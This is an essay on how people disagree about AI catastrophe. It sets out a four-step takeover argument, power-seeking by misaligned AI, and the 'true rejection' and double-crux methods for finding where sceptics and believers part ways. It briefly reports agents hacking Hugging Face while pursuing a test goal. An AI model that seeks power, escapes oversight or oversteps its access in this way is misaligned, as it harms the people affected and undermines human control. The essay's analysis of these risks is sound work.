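# True rejections in debates about AI catastrophe: telling doubts about takeover from doubts about building powerful AI and about AI values

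## The argument for AI catastrophe and three places to reject it

The argument for AI catastrophe is that if companies or governments build artificial intelligence that outperforms people, it may take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill everyone in the process. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out a well-known version. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people in the field signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings of catastrophe were back in the news in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces them largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

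Many people reject the argument, but at different places. Some think machines will never reach human level, while others think they will reach it and be harmless. Sometimes the reason a person gives is different from the one that persuaded them, which is hard to notice without knowing the argument's parts.

### Four steps

In its shortest fair form the argument runs like this:

1. Someone builds powerful AI.
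2. That AI has goals that conflict with ours.
3. It is able to take control.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, such as research, programming and planning. Many writers call roughly this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in all relevant domains. Writers blur the two, but the difference matters because a person can expect powerful AI within ten years and still consider superintelligence a fantasy. Some versions of the argument require only powerful AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, and think that could be enough for catastrophe.

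An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, and aligned if they do not. A misaligned AI need not have malice or an inner life; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that it would have to be conscious to be a threat. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about misaligned AI for two decades, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about the pieces it captures and takes them because that helps it win. The usual explanation for why an AI with some odd goal would come into conflict with people is instrumental convergence: money, computing power, control and not being switched off help with almost any goal. The resulting claim, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises it, is that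 artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power.

A takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive control over the world's future against human wishes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover could happen without an existential catastrophe, since an AI could run the world and leave people alive and fairly comfortable. The argument therefore needs another assumption to get from steps three and four to catastrophe, which most versions cover only briefly. It must assume that life under AI control would be terrible or short.

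People who accept the argument do not all rely mainly on the same step. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study of what people say in debates about AI risk, broke the speakers' arguments into chains of steps. In the most relevant pattern, found in 14 chains from 12 speakers, AI becomes vastly more capable, pursues goals at odds with human welfare, gathers resources and protects itself along the way, and eventually displaces humanity. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, hardly mention goals. In these, the speakers argue that people cannot control a far smarter entity because it can predict and exploit them.

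The four steps don't cover misuse, so a person who fears misuse most has not yet said which step they think is false. Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about some humans using AI to oppress and kill others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that even a fully aligned AGI carries catastrophic risks, because by definition it pursues human goals.

### A conditional claim and an unconditional one

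In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

That is a conditional claim. It resembles "if anyone drinks from this bottle, they will die", which a person can believe while expecting nobody to drink. The unconditional claim that catastrophe is likely needs the further premise that somebody will build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly leave that premise open, writing that superintelligence does not exist yet and that "its creation can yet be prevented". A review in Lawfare also describes the book's real focus as what would happen if engineers succeeded.

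So the reply "superintelligence is a century away" answers only the unconditional claim, not the conditional one on the book's cover. MIRI also holds the unconditional claim, provided there is no aggressive policy response. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without such a policy response. That figure includes the chance that superintelligence is built, so someone who doubts it will be built has reason to dispute the figure.

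The conditional claim is also narrower than the title suggests. It covers only superintelligence built with roughly today's methods, so AI that merely equals people would not test it. Someone who expects the first superintelligence in 2090, from a science nobody has invented yet, does not contradict it. Disagreeing with the book requires arguing that a superintelligence built with present methods would leave at least some people alive. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, does address this claim, and objects that the book states it in bold but never argues for it.

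### Three doubts

Doubt about building is doubt that sufficiently powerful AI will exist within the period under discussion. For example, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander quotes the psychologist's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence.

People who doubt takeover grant that powerful AI gets built, and even that it tries to take over, but deny that it could succeed. They tend to point to obstacles in the physical world or to safeguards such as those around nuclear weapons.

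The objection about values has two versions. One is that such an AI would not want to take control, and the other is that its taking control would not be bad. The milder form of the first version requires very little of the AI's values. It would hold for an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and could pursue it without getting in anyone's way.

Step four of the argument, that nobody stops the AI in time, doesn't need a separate doubt because two of the three doubts already cover it. Someone who expects governments to ban the research before the AI exists doubts that powerful AI will be built, and someone who expects people to catch and disable an AI that is already trying to seize power doubts that the takeover will succeed.

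In public debate, people often don't say which step of the argument they reject. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, told a reporter that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" and called them science fiction, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. He may have precise reasons that the short quotation left out, but it doesn't show which step he thinks is false. It would help to ask a conditional question, which grants a premise for the sake of argument and asks what the person would then believe. For example, if powerful AI existed and tried to take over, would it succeed?

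### Ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* covers the same topic by asking how humanity might survive. Cappelen and colleagues start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false. In a technical plateau, the science needed to build such systems proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Under oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

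These categories only partly match the three doubts. Both plateaus go with doubt about building, alignment with the objection about values, and oversight with doubt about takeover, but the paper defines "extremely powerful" AI as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Suppose an engineer expects AI to do every office job by 2035 but is sure that no amount of cleverness could defeat eight billion people who own the power stations. We would ordinarily say she doubts takeover. On the paper's definition, however, her AI never becomes extremely powerful, so she belongs under technical plateau with people who think machines will never manage the office jobs. Grouping them together is harmless for estimating the odds of survival, but it hides the difference that would explain why they disagree.

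The outcomes differ too. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive, over a few thousand years. They do not count a loss of political control alone. In one of their happier variants, AI systems take over world government but otherwise leave people to flourish, so the same outcome counts as both takeover and survival.

Other stories are possible besides these four. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive because aligned AIs hold misaligned ones in check. This story fits under doubt about takeover, because the misaligned AIs try to take over and the aligned ones stop them. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a fifth story and say they never regarded their list as uniquely correct. They also concede that a missing story makes their estimate of the danger an upper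 bound, though they doubt the overestimate is large.

They say another advantage of the method is that it puts the burden of proof on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has to explain how we would survive a danger that hasn't been established. The method still works well for locating a disagreement, because "which of these do you expect?" is much harder to evade than "do you buy the argument?".

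### Three people who all say 1%

A person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI goes by the name P(doom), and people often state it without a definition or a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, Franzen reports. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that 10% for the same outcome seemed not unreasonable, adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. MIRI's 90% has a policy condition attached and no date. Even where two such numbers agree, they can conceal quite different beliefs, and a little multiplication shows how:

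P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(hostile goals, if built) × P(takeover succeeds, if both)

"Hostile" here means having goals that would lead the AI to try to take control, with catastrophic results if it succeeded. The "if" in each factor is essential. The last factor is the probability of success in a world where the AI exists and is already trying, which may be very different from how likely a successful takeover seems today. In Joseph Carlsmith's longer, six-premise version of the argument, each premise is conditional on the earlier ones for the same reason.

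Now take three invented people.

| | Built | Hostile goals, if built | Takeover succeeds, if both | Total | Total, if built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | 70% | 71% | 1% | 50% |
| Ben | 90% | 70% | 1.6% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Cara | 90% | 1.6% | 70% | 1% | 1.1% |

The three sceptics would look identical in a survey that asked only for P(doom). They differ when asked how likely catastrophe is if someone builds powerful AI. Ada says 50%, more than forty times the chance that Ben or Cara would give. Separating Ben from Cara takes a second question, about how likely catastrophe is if an AI is already trying to take over. Ben says 1.6% and Cara says 70%.

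Each of them would also become alarmed if they changed their mind on just one point. If Ada adopted the others' 90% estimate that powerful AI will be built, her total would rise to about 45%. Ben's would rise to the same figure if he adopted Ada's view of takeover, and Cara's would rise to 44% if she adopted Ben's view of the AI's goals. But an argument that persuades one of them may not affect another. Ben and Cara would learn little from another year of fast progress because they already expect powerful AI, but for Ada that is the evidence that matters.

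An event can bear on more than one factor. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. Cara should find that uncomfortable, since the agents pursued their goal in a way nobody would have wanted. Ben might raise his 1.6% a little because the agents coordinated, though breaking into one website is far less than controlling the world. Ada could reasonably stay near 2% if she doubts that machines will ever match people across most kinds of work.

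The same article calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable", and Big Technology is right that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Multiplying guesses doesn't make them more accurate, and their errors compound. In *AI Survival Stories*, a pessimist who gives each of the four stories a 10% chance if the earlier ones fail gets a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets one in ten thousand. The paper describes this as a 6,561-fold difference over the chance of survival, but that is the ratio between the chances of destruction. The chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three. The comparison of Ada, Ben and Cara still works, because it only requires that each can say which step seems far less likely than the rest.

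Where someone rejects the argument also matters for policy. Cappelen and colleagues reason that someone who expects the technology to stall should worry about smaller harms such as misinformation, someone who relies on oversight should fund tools that detect and disable rogue systems, and someone who relies on good AI values should fund alignment research and perhaps treat AI systems well. Ben and Cara therefore have work to fund, provided they think it is needed to keep the risk low. If Cara believes that intelligent systems will have good values automatically, she has no reason to fund anything. What Ada should do about her 2% also depends on her reason for it. She can do nothing if she thinks the science is too hard, but if she thinks governments will ban the research, her estimate depends on a ban that does not yet exist and that every country with an interest in breaking it would have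 to keep.

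## What a true rejection is

Unlike Ada, Ben and Cara, real people often don't know which step of the argument they doubt, and some give a reason that had little to do with how they came to disbelieve it. The reason that did lead someone to disbelieve is usually called their "true rejection", a term from Yudkowsky's December 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*. He was writing about people who dismissed his ideas on superintelligence and, when asked why, said that he had no PhD.

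Yudkowsky suspected that his lack of a PhD had little to do with why listeners rejected his claims. On his account, the listener hears about superintelligence, thinks of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and immediately rejects the idea. The listener looks for a justification only when somebody asks "why not?", and the missing degree is an easy one to find. By the true reason, Yudkowsky means "whichever causes were decisive as a matter of historical fact" when the rejection first occurred. He explicitly distinguishes this from the best reason anyone could offer.

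His evidence is that he also lacked a PhD when he wrote about human rationality, and nobody seemed to mind. He predicts that if he got one, the same people would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He estimates that credentials alone would start to override a stranger's first impression at around the level of a Nobel Prize.

Readers disputed this in the comments. One said that "come back when you have a PhD" usually means only that a PhD would make someone's argument worth the time it takes to find the mistake in it. That can be an honest reason for not listening, and a doctorate would remove it without convincing anyone. Another pointed out that readers can try out advice on rationality for themselves but can't do so with predictions about superintelligence, so it makes sense to ask for credentials only for the predictions.

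Yudkowsky also gives the real case of Eric Drexler, who promoted molecular nanotechnology, or building machines with atomic precision. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a PhD. He spent six years writing up the details, earned a doctorate under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and produced the book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky names none of these critics and says only that he hadn't heard of any changing their minds, which is thin evidence. The critics may also have sincerely wanted technical details that the book didn't provide. One commenter complained that it doesn't address what a chemist would ask, such as how to synthesise the structures.

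### Reasons that are hard to share

When two careful people still disagree after a first exchange, Yudkowsky expects the real sources of their disagreement to be hard to communicate or hard to expose. The respectable sources on his list are uncommon but solid scientific knowledge, a large gap in background, intuitions that are hard to put into words, a professional outlook, and patterns learnt from experience. The less flattering ones include habit, an emotional stake in the conclusion, fear of exposing a past mistake, and self-deception to protect one's pride.

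A true rejection can be a better reason than the stated one. An engineer who has watched twenty confident project schedules slip may distrust forecasts of powerful AI because of that experience, yet talk about consciousness when someone asks why she doubts them. Refuting what she said about consciousness doesn't address her experience, which may be some reason to doubt the forecasts.

Yudkowsky thinks both sides should ask themselves whether they have given their true rejection. He is much warier of diagnosing the other person in public, which in his experience makes a conversation degenerate very fast. He would allow a humble question, such as whether an objection comes from the simple reason just given or from a professional outlook, but would leave the more embarrassing possibilities for the other person to consider privately. Two days later, according to *[SEQ RERUN] True Sources of Disagreement*,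 he tried something similar by publishing his guesses at the sticking points in the "AI FOOM" debate, his argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve itself explosively.

### The start of a doubt and what keeps it going

"True rejection" can mean what first caused a disbelief, what sustains it now, or the best argument for it. Yudkowsky defines it as the first cause, not the best argument. But his Drexler example tests what sustains the disbelief, because it is about whether critics changed their minds years later, after their demand was met.

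Suppose a woman dismissed AI takeover in 2010 because it sounded like *The Terminator*, then spent fifteen years in computer security and came to believe that defenders would contain a rogue AI. By the strict definition, her true rejection is still the resemblance to the film. But that resemblance no longer matters to her, so anyone who wants to change her mind should talk to her about security. The strongest argument against takeover might be in a paper on the physical limits of computation that she has never read. That argument would bear on whether she is right, but it isn't part of why she believes what she does.

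People can also hold a conclusion while thinking poorly of the arguments for it. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* says that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people design it specifically not to, or never create it. Yet its author, who has thought about the subject since 2008, considers the arguments on both sides bad, including the evolutionary ones in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Refuting that book would not change the author's mind, since the author has already rejected much of it.

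### People with several reasons

In reply to the essay, Hanson wrote that there need not be one true objection, since many factors can together produce an estimate. Another commenter added that more than one factor might be decisive on its own. Both possibilities complicate the obvious test of answering the stated objection and seeing whether the person changes their mind.

Dan, for example, thinks that powerful AI is two centuries away and that people could always switch it off. Either belief alone would be enough to reassure him. If a friend persuades him that powerful AI will arrive in ten years, Dan still won't worry, because he still thinks people could switch it off. The friend may wrongly conclude that the two centuries were an excuse, even though Dan sincerely believed in that timeline. The friend could make the same mistake about the off switch by arguing against that first. To see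 that both reasons matter, the friend has to remove both together.

Suppose Eve starts at even odds and has three independent reasons for doubt, each of which cuts the odds of catastrophe by a factor of five. Her odds are then 1 to 125, or about 0.8%. If one reason fails, they become 1 to 25, or about 3.8%. Her estimate has almost quintupled, but she would still say no if asked whether she believes the catastrophe will happen, so a yes-or-no question would make it look as though the reason had no effect.

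One commenter who had worked in sales described asking reluctant customers to list all their objections before trying to address any of them. There were usually about three. Getting the whole list first helps with Dan and Eve, although it still relies on people knowing their own reasons.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people can be confidently wrong about why they made a choice. The classic paper is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

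In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later named products. Those who had learnt "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students tended to say they named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and explain them with the same everyday theories an onlooker would use.

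Critics have since narrowed that conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effects show up only in comparisons across a group, while each participant sees a single choice. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more reliably while working on a problem than when they explain themselves afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks reexamined the stockings study in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, then position affected their choice only by setting the order of comparison, and they were right to deny that position itself had swayed them.

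Choice-blindness experiments go further and ask people to defend a choice they never made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then came off the form, reversing the meaning of two statements the person had already rated. Asked to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. About half argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had marked minutes earlier.

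Hall and colleagues repeated the trick with political questions during a Swedish general election and published the results in 2013. Participants caught no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted a summary score that put them in the opposing political camp. Afterwards 48% were open to switching coalitions, whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10%.

The results show that people can sincerely give reasons for a view that never came from those reasons, but not that the reasons people give for views they really hold are usually false. Someone who sees their own tick on a form has good reason to trust it, and may be explaining what they take to be a considered answer.

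A follow-up by Strandberg and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), found that people who accepted a reversed answer still leaned towards it a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also argued for it. So a reason someone invents on the spot can help sustain a belief. The listener who seized on Yudkowsky's missing PhD might really come to rely on that objection after repeating it for a year.

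A related finding, called moral dumbfounding, is that people may keep a judgement after running out of reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported it in 2000 from interviews with about thirty students. In the best-known story they used, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Most students condemned it and pointed to harms the story had ruled out. When the interviewer reminded them of this, they often dropped the reason, kept the verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it.

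Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disagreed in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that participants tended not to believe the siblings' actions were really harmless. That doubt is a good reason to disapprove, even if an interviewer has ruled it out. Once they took such beliefs into account, the rate of dumbfounding was not significantly different from zero. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the judgement rests on it. They counted a reason only if participants also brought it up unprompted and, in two of their three studies, applied it consistently to other cases. Few participants met that standard, and the studies again found dumbfounding.

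Debates about AI invite the same misunderstanding. A sceptic who is asked to suppose that an AI is hostile and far cleverer than they are may think the premise absurd and reject it without saying so. If they then go on saying that humans would win, they may look as though they have no reason.

None of these experiments involved people who had thought about a subject for years and written down their reasons. The experiments justify asking a sceptic or a believer for their reasons twice, but not assuming that the first answer was wrong.

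### Doubts that deny no particular step

Some people can explain their doubts clearly even though the doubts don't target any particular step of the argument. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, described doubts of this kind in *My Highly Personal Skepticism Braindump on Existential Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He considers the risk important but is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He is wary of long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, because small errors can add up without any single step looking false. He is also concerned about selection effects. If far more people look for arguments that AI is dangerous than for replies to them, a newcomer will find an impressive number of such arguments whether or not AI is dangerous. He also distrusts how beliefs form and spread in the community most worried about AI, where social pressure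 can be part of what persuades people.

Someone with these doubts could go through the four steps, find each fairly plausible, and still refuse the conclusion. If asked which premise they deny, they would either have no answer or make one up to satisfy the questioner. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* gives a partly similar account. Its author objects to long lists of claims that nobody has organised into a single argument. The main example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. But the author also calls some specific assumptions false, including a fast takeoff, and describes the resulting estimate of 2–20% as "very low", though 20% is one chance in five.

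Distrust of a long chain of argument is only a reason to move back towards what one would have thought without it, and people differ about what that is. A person who starts from "most predictions of apocalypse fail" will end up calm, while someone who starts from "making things smarter than us sounds dangerous" will not, and can point out that the case for safety often has many steps too. Even if they agreed about every flaw in the chain, they would still partly disagree because they started from different views.

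### Testing believers

Believers can misreport their reasons just as easily. According to Gyges's summary in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, by the blogger 1a3orn, says that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because any particular argument convinced them. The essay also argues that having many arguments is no merit. If a believer has fifty arguments and stays just as confident when one fails, or when ten do, a critic can reasonably ask whether the belief ever depended on them.

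Gyges argues that two developments should have lowered people's confidence in doom. Modern AI needs so much computing power and electricity that a superintelligence probably can't emerge unnoticed from someone's basement, and human values have turned out to be relatively easy to convey to a language model. Since believers did not change their position, Gyges concludes that it isn't based on the evidence.

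This inference is too quick, because a believer may be like Dan. Someone who feared a basement superintelligence, and separately feared a large company losing control of its own system, can drop the first fear and remain very worried. Believers also dispute that the second development matters much, arguing that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. Different believers also have different reasons, so the inference is stronger when applied to one person who once called the basement scenario a main reason for a 90% estimate, has since stopped believing in that scenario, and still says 90%.

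Yudkowsky was already arguing about superintelligence in 2008, several years before deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, came to dominate AI. So his worry can't have started with facts about current techniques, although his 2025 book with Soares ties its central claim to them. Those facts may still be what keeps him nearly certain of catastrophe. One could find out by asking him how likely catastrophe would be if someone built superintelligence in a completely different way.

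*The Education of a Doomer* (2026) describes how a blogger went from being excited about AI to being extremely concerned. For each of several topics, it sets out the blogger's earlier belief, why it seemed right and what changed it. On economics, for instance, the earlier belief rested on history, since automation had eliminated nearly all the jobs of 1790 without causing mass unemployment. This detail gives critics more specific claims to check than most conversion stories do. But the blogger wrote the account from memory after the conversion, so it could leave out causes the blogger never noticed.

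### Why the cause of a belief does not refute it

Suppose we learn that a sceptic rejected AI risk because the people who believed in it seemed weird. The argument for AI risk might still be wrong. It is the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be wrong. Both sides can do this indefinitely in debates about AI, with sceptics saying that believers read too much science fiction and believers saying that sceptics can't bear to think about their own deaths.

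Learning what caused a belief can still give someone a reason to reconsider it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, observes that people respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence, and that being rational includes taking those imperfections into account. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a distinction about meaning that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted and those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected. He found it hard to believe that Oxford had simply given him better reasons. This was a reason to recheck the arguments with less trust in his first reaction, though it didn't make the distinction false. A sceptic who traces her doubt to *The Terminator* and a believer who traces his alarm to the friends he made at university have the same reason to recheck their arguments.

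The cause of an opinion matters in a different way to a third person who treats that opinion as evidence. A researcher's alarm is evidence of danger only to the extent that she would be more likely to feel it if the danger were real. If she picked it up from her colleagues and would be equally alarmed either way, the listener should return to what they thought before hearing from her. They should not become less worried than that, because her bad reason for alarm is not evidence of safety. The same applies to a famous sceptic who is confident because they always have been.

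## What a crux is and how people look for one

A person's true rejection lies in the past, so it is hard to check and may no longer matter. Asking what would change their mind today is often more useful. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question.

The original cause of a doubt is often also its crux. Suppose Femi, an electrician, hears that AI might take over the world and immediately rejects the idea because computers need electricity and people can cut it off. Years later he still thinks so, but he would start to worry if he came to believe that an AI could keep its power on against people who wanted it off.

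A person's true rejection can differ from her crux. Suppose a woman dismissed AI takeover because it sounded like *The Terminator*, and now, after years in computer security, trusts defenders to contain a rogue AI. Her true rejection is the resemblance to the film. If losing her trust in the defenders would make her start to worry, that trust is her crux.

A stated crux is a prediction about what would change one's own mind, so people can get it wrong, just as they can misremember why they first doubted. But later events can test the prediction. Suppose someone says she doubts an AI takeover because the best defenders would stop a rogue AI. If a rogue AI gets past them, she will either change her mind or find out that she had another reason for doubting.

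Some people have reasons but no simple crux. Dan, the invented sceptic, has two separate reasons to stay calm: powerful AI will not arrive soon, and people could switch it off. His crux is that at least one of these is true. Neither is a crux by itself, because if he gave up one, he would still have the other.

### Double crux, step by step

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in California that runs workshops on reasoning, popularised this use of the word. In 2016 Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, published a description of a method called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for one claim that is a crux for both of them. His main example is whether middle school pupils should wear uniforms.

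1. **Find a disagreement.** One person thinks pupils should wear uniforms and the other thinks they shouldn't. A difference in confidence also counts, such as 60% against 90%.
2. **Make it concrete.** The two define their terms and look for specific cases. Sabien considers "uniforms make students feel better about themselves" a start, but would prefer something people could measure. Some disagreements disappear at this step, which he counts as a success.
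3. **Look for a double crux.** Each person lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. Anyone who can't say why they favour uniforms can try describing the better school they expect to result. The first person might find that she favours uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The second thinks this is "optimistic bullshit". If she would give up on uniforms on learning that they had no such effect, and he would accept them on learning that they did, they have found a double crux.
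4. **Check it.** Both imagine the claim settled each way and notice whether their conclusion really moves. Someone who has just declared that uniforms would halve bullying may pause here and realise that he doesn't believe it.
5. **Repeat.** The claim about clothes may still be too vague to test, so they look for a crux beneath it, and carry on until they reach something that research or an experiment could settle.

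The pair don't have to agree. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, defines victory as accepting the same if-then statements. For instance, both might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. Sabien also allows that one person's conclusion may not change after the pair check their claim. He writes that if someone showed him that dress codes neither reduce distraction nor soften class divisions, he might stop supporting them, or he might discover other reasons he hadn't stated. So a failed double crux can reveal that a stated objection wasn't the person's real reason for disagreeing.

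The method requires both people to think they might be wrong and to assume that the other is arguing in good faith. CFAR warns that if only one of them knows the method, asking an angry opponent for their underlying reasons can sound like a trap. Sabien also assumes that almost any well-defined question has a true answer. One reader objected that his example about uniforms may not have one, since it depends on what "should" means. Two parents could agree about every effect of uniforms and still disagree because one of them cares more about letting children dress as they like.

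Another reader complained that people who use the method examine their own beliefs when they should look up facts, and compared them to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. Two friends could make the same mistake if they argued about whether an AI could seize a power grid without knowing how a grid works.

### The objection that cruxes are rare

In *Contra double crux*, Gregory Lewis (2017) doubts that careful people have many cruxes. He argues that a considered belief usually rests on many reasons, and that losing any one of them would not overturn it. If someone convinced him that the existence of evil is no argument against God, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical of God's existence. Nor would he expect a believer who lost the same argument to give up their faith.

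Eve, the invented sceptic with three independent reasons for doubt, is in this position. Each of her reasons matters, but none is a crux. If she gave up two of them, her estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 17%, and she would have to give up all three to reach 50%.

Even when both people have cruxes, they may not share one. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher, about whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis thought it wasn't, and expected to change his mind substantially if he lost. But he saw no reason for Shulman to do the same if Shulman lost, since Shulman's good opinion of MIRI might rest on other evidence.

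In the discussion that followed, Lewis added a test. If giving up a claim C would make you give up a belief B, then B can't be true without C, so you shouldn't be more confident of B than of C. Someone who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, is inconsistent if they call the recession their crux. Lewis offered to bet that even people trained in finding cruxes would break this rule more than a quarter of the time.

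The rule is a little too strict, because "giving up" a belief may only mean thinking it less likely than not. The standard formula for combining the two cases is:

P(B) = P(B if C) × P(C) + P(B if not C) × P(not C)

If C is a crux for B in the looser sense, P(B if not C) must be below 50%. If P(C) is 60%, P(B) must then be below 60% + (50% × 40%), or 80%. So the person who is 90% sure about taxes fails the looser test too.

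This is a useful check on what people say in debates about AI. Suppose Ivan is 99% sure there will be no catastrophe. He says his crux is that people could always switch the AI off, and he is 80% sure of that. Even if an off switch made catastrophe impossible, these numbers imply that he would still be at least 95% sure of safety without one, so the off switch isn't his crux. Likewise, suppose someone is 95% sure of doom and says her crux is that nobody will solve alignment, which she is 80% sure of. She would still be at least 75% sure of doom if somebody solved it.

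CFAR's staff defended the method in the comments. Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor, agreed that double crux is hard to use, and most of the complete successes he could recall were between CFAR staff. But he thought many reasons often depend on a single assumption that nobody has mentioned. For example, he has plenty of evidence, including textbooks and school experiments, that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but none of it would matter if he learned he was on the Moon. He also described a real argument about open borders in which one person was astonished to learn that the other expected immigration to stay almost at its current level. They settled that point with published statistics and a rough calculation.

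Sabien replied that most people don't carefully weigh many reasons most of the time, even if Lewis does. He said he would value the method highly if people could find a double crux in 40–70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it at 10–25%. A CFAR colleague named Dan said that 49% of 124 workshop participants who tried the method for about twenty minutes reported finding a double crux. Those who did rated the value of their conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, against 7.56 for the rest.

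That 49% is some evidence against Lewis, though the participants chose their own disagreements and judged their own success. The ratings arguably help him, since people who found no double crux liked their conversations nearly as much. That would be expected if most of the benefit came from being curious and cooperative, as Lewis believes. He also pointed out that a chiropractor could produce satisfied customers too. Sabien described one informal comparison, in which half of a workshop learned double crux and the other half discussed how conversations go wrong. The first half did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards, but only they had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which may explain the difference. Sabien acknowledges in the handbook that the method has not been formally studied.

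Others suggested that people who can't find a true crux should look for the reason that would most change their confidence. Lewis thought this was good advice but no longer double crux. It is close to what he says good philosophers already do. They each offer their strongest considerations, discuss them in order of how likely they are to shift someone's confidence, and move on when a topic stops being productive.

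Lewis's objection seems right about beliefs that someone has spent years weighing. The method looks better suited to practical choices between people with similar aims. Dan from CFAR recommends it for cases like two co-founders arguing over what their startup should focus on, or two members of an online forum deciding whether to revive the forum or build a new one.

The argument for AI catastrophe is an awkward case because it is a chain of steps. A believer who relies on it needs every step to hold, so each step is a crux for them, however many reasons support that step. A sceptic needs only one step to fail, and one who thinks two steps fail, like the invented Dan, may have no single crux.

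### Passing for the other side

People can also fail to find a crux because one of them is arguing with a view that the other doesn't hold. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to detect this, the ideological Turing test. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation. Caplan wanted to know whether people could pass for their political opponents.

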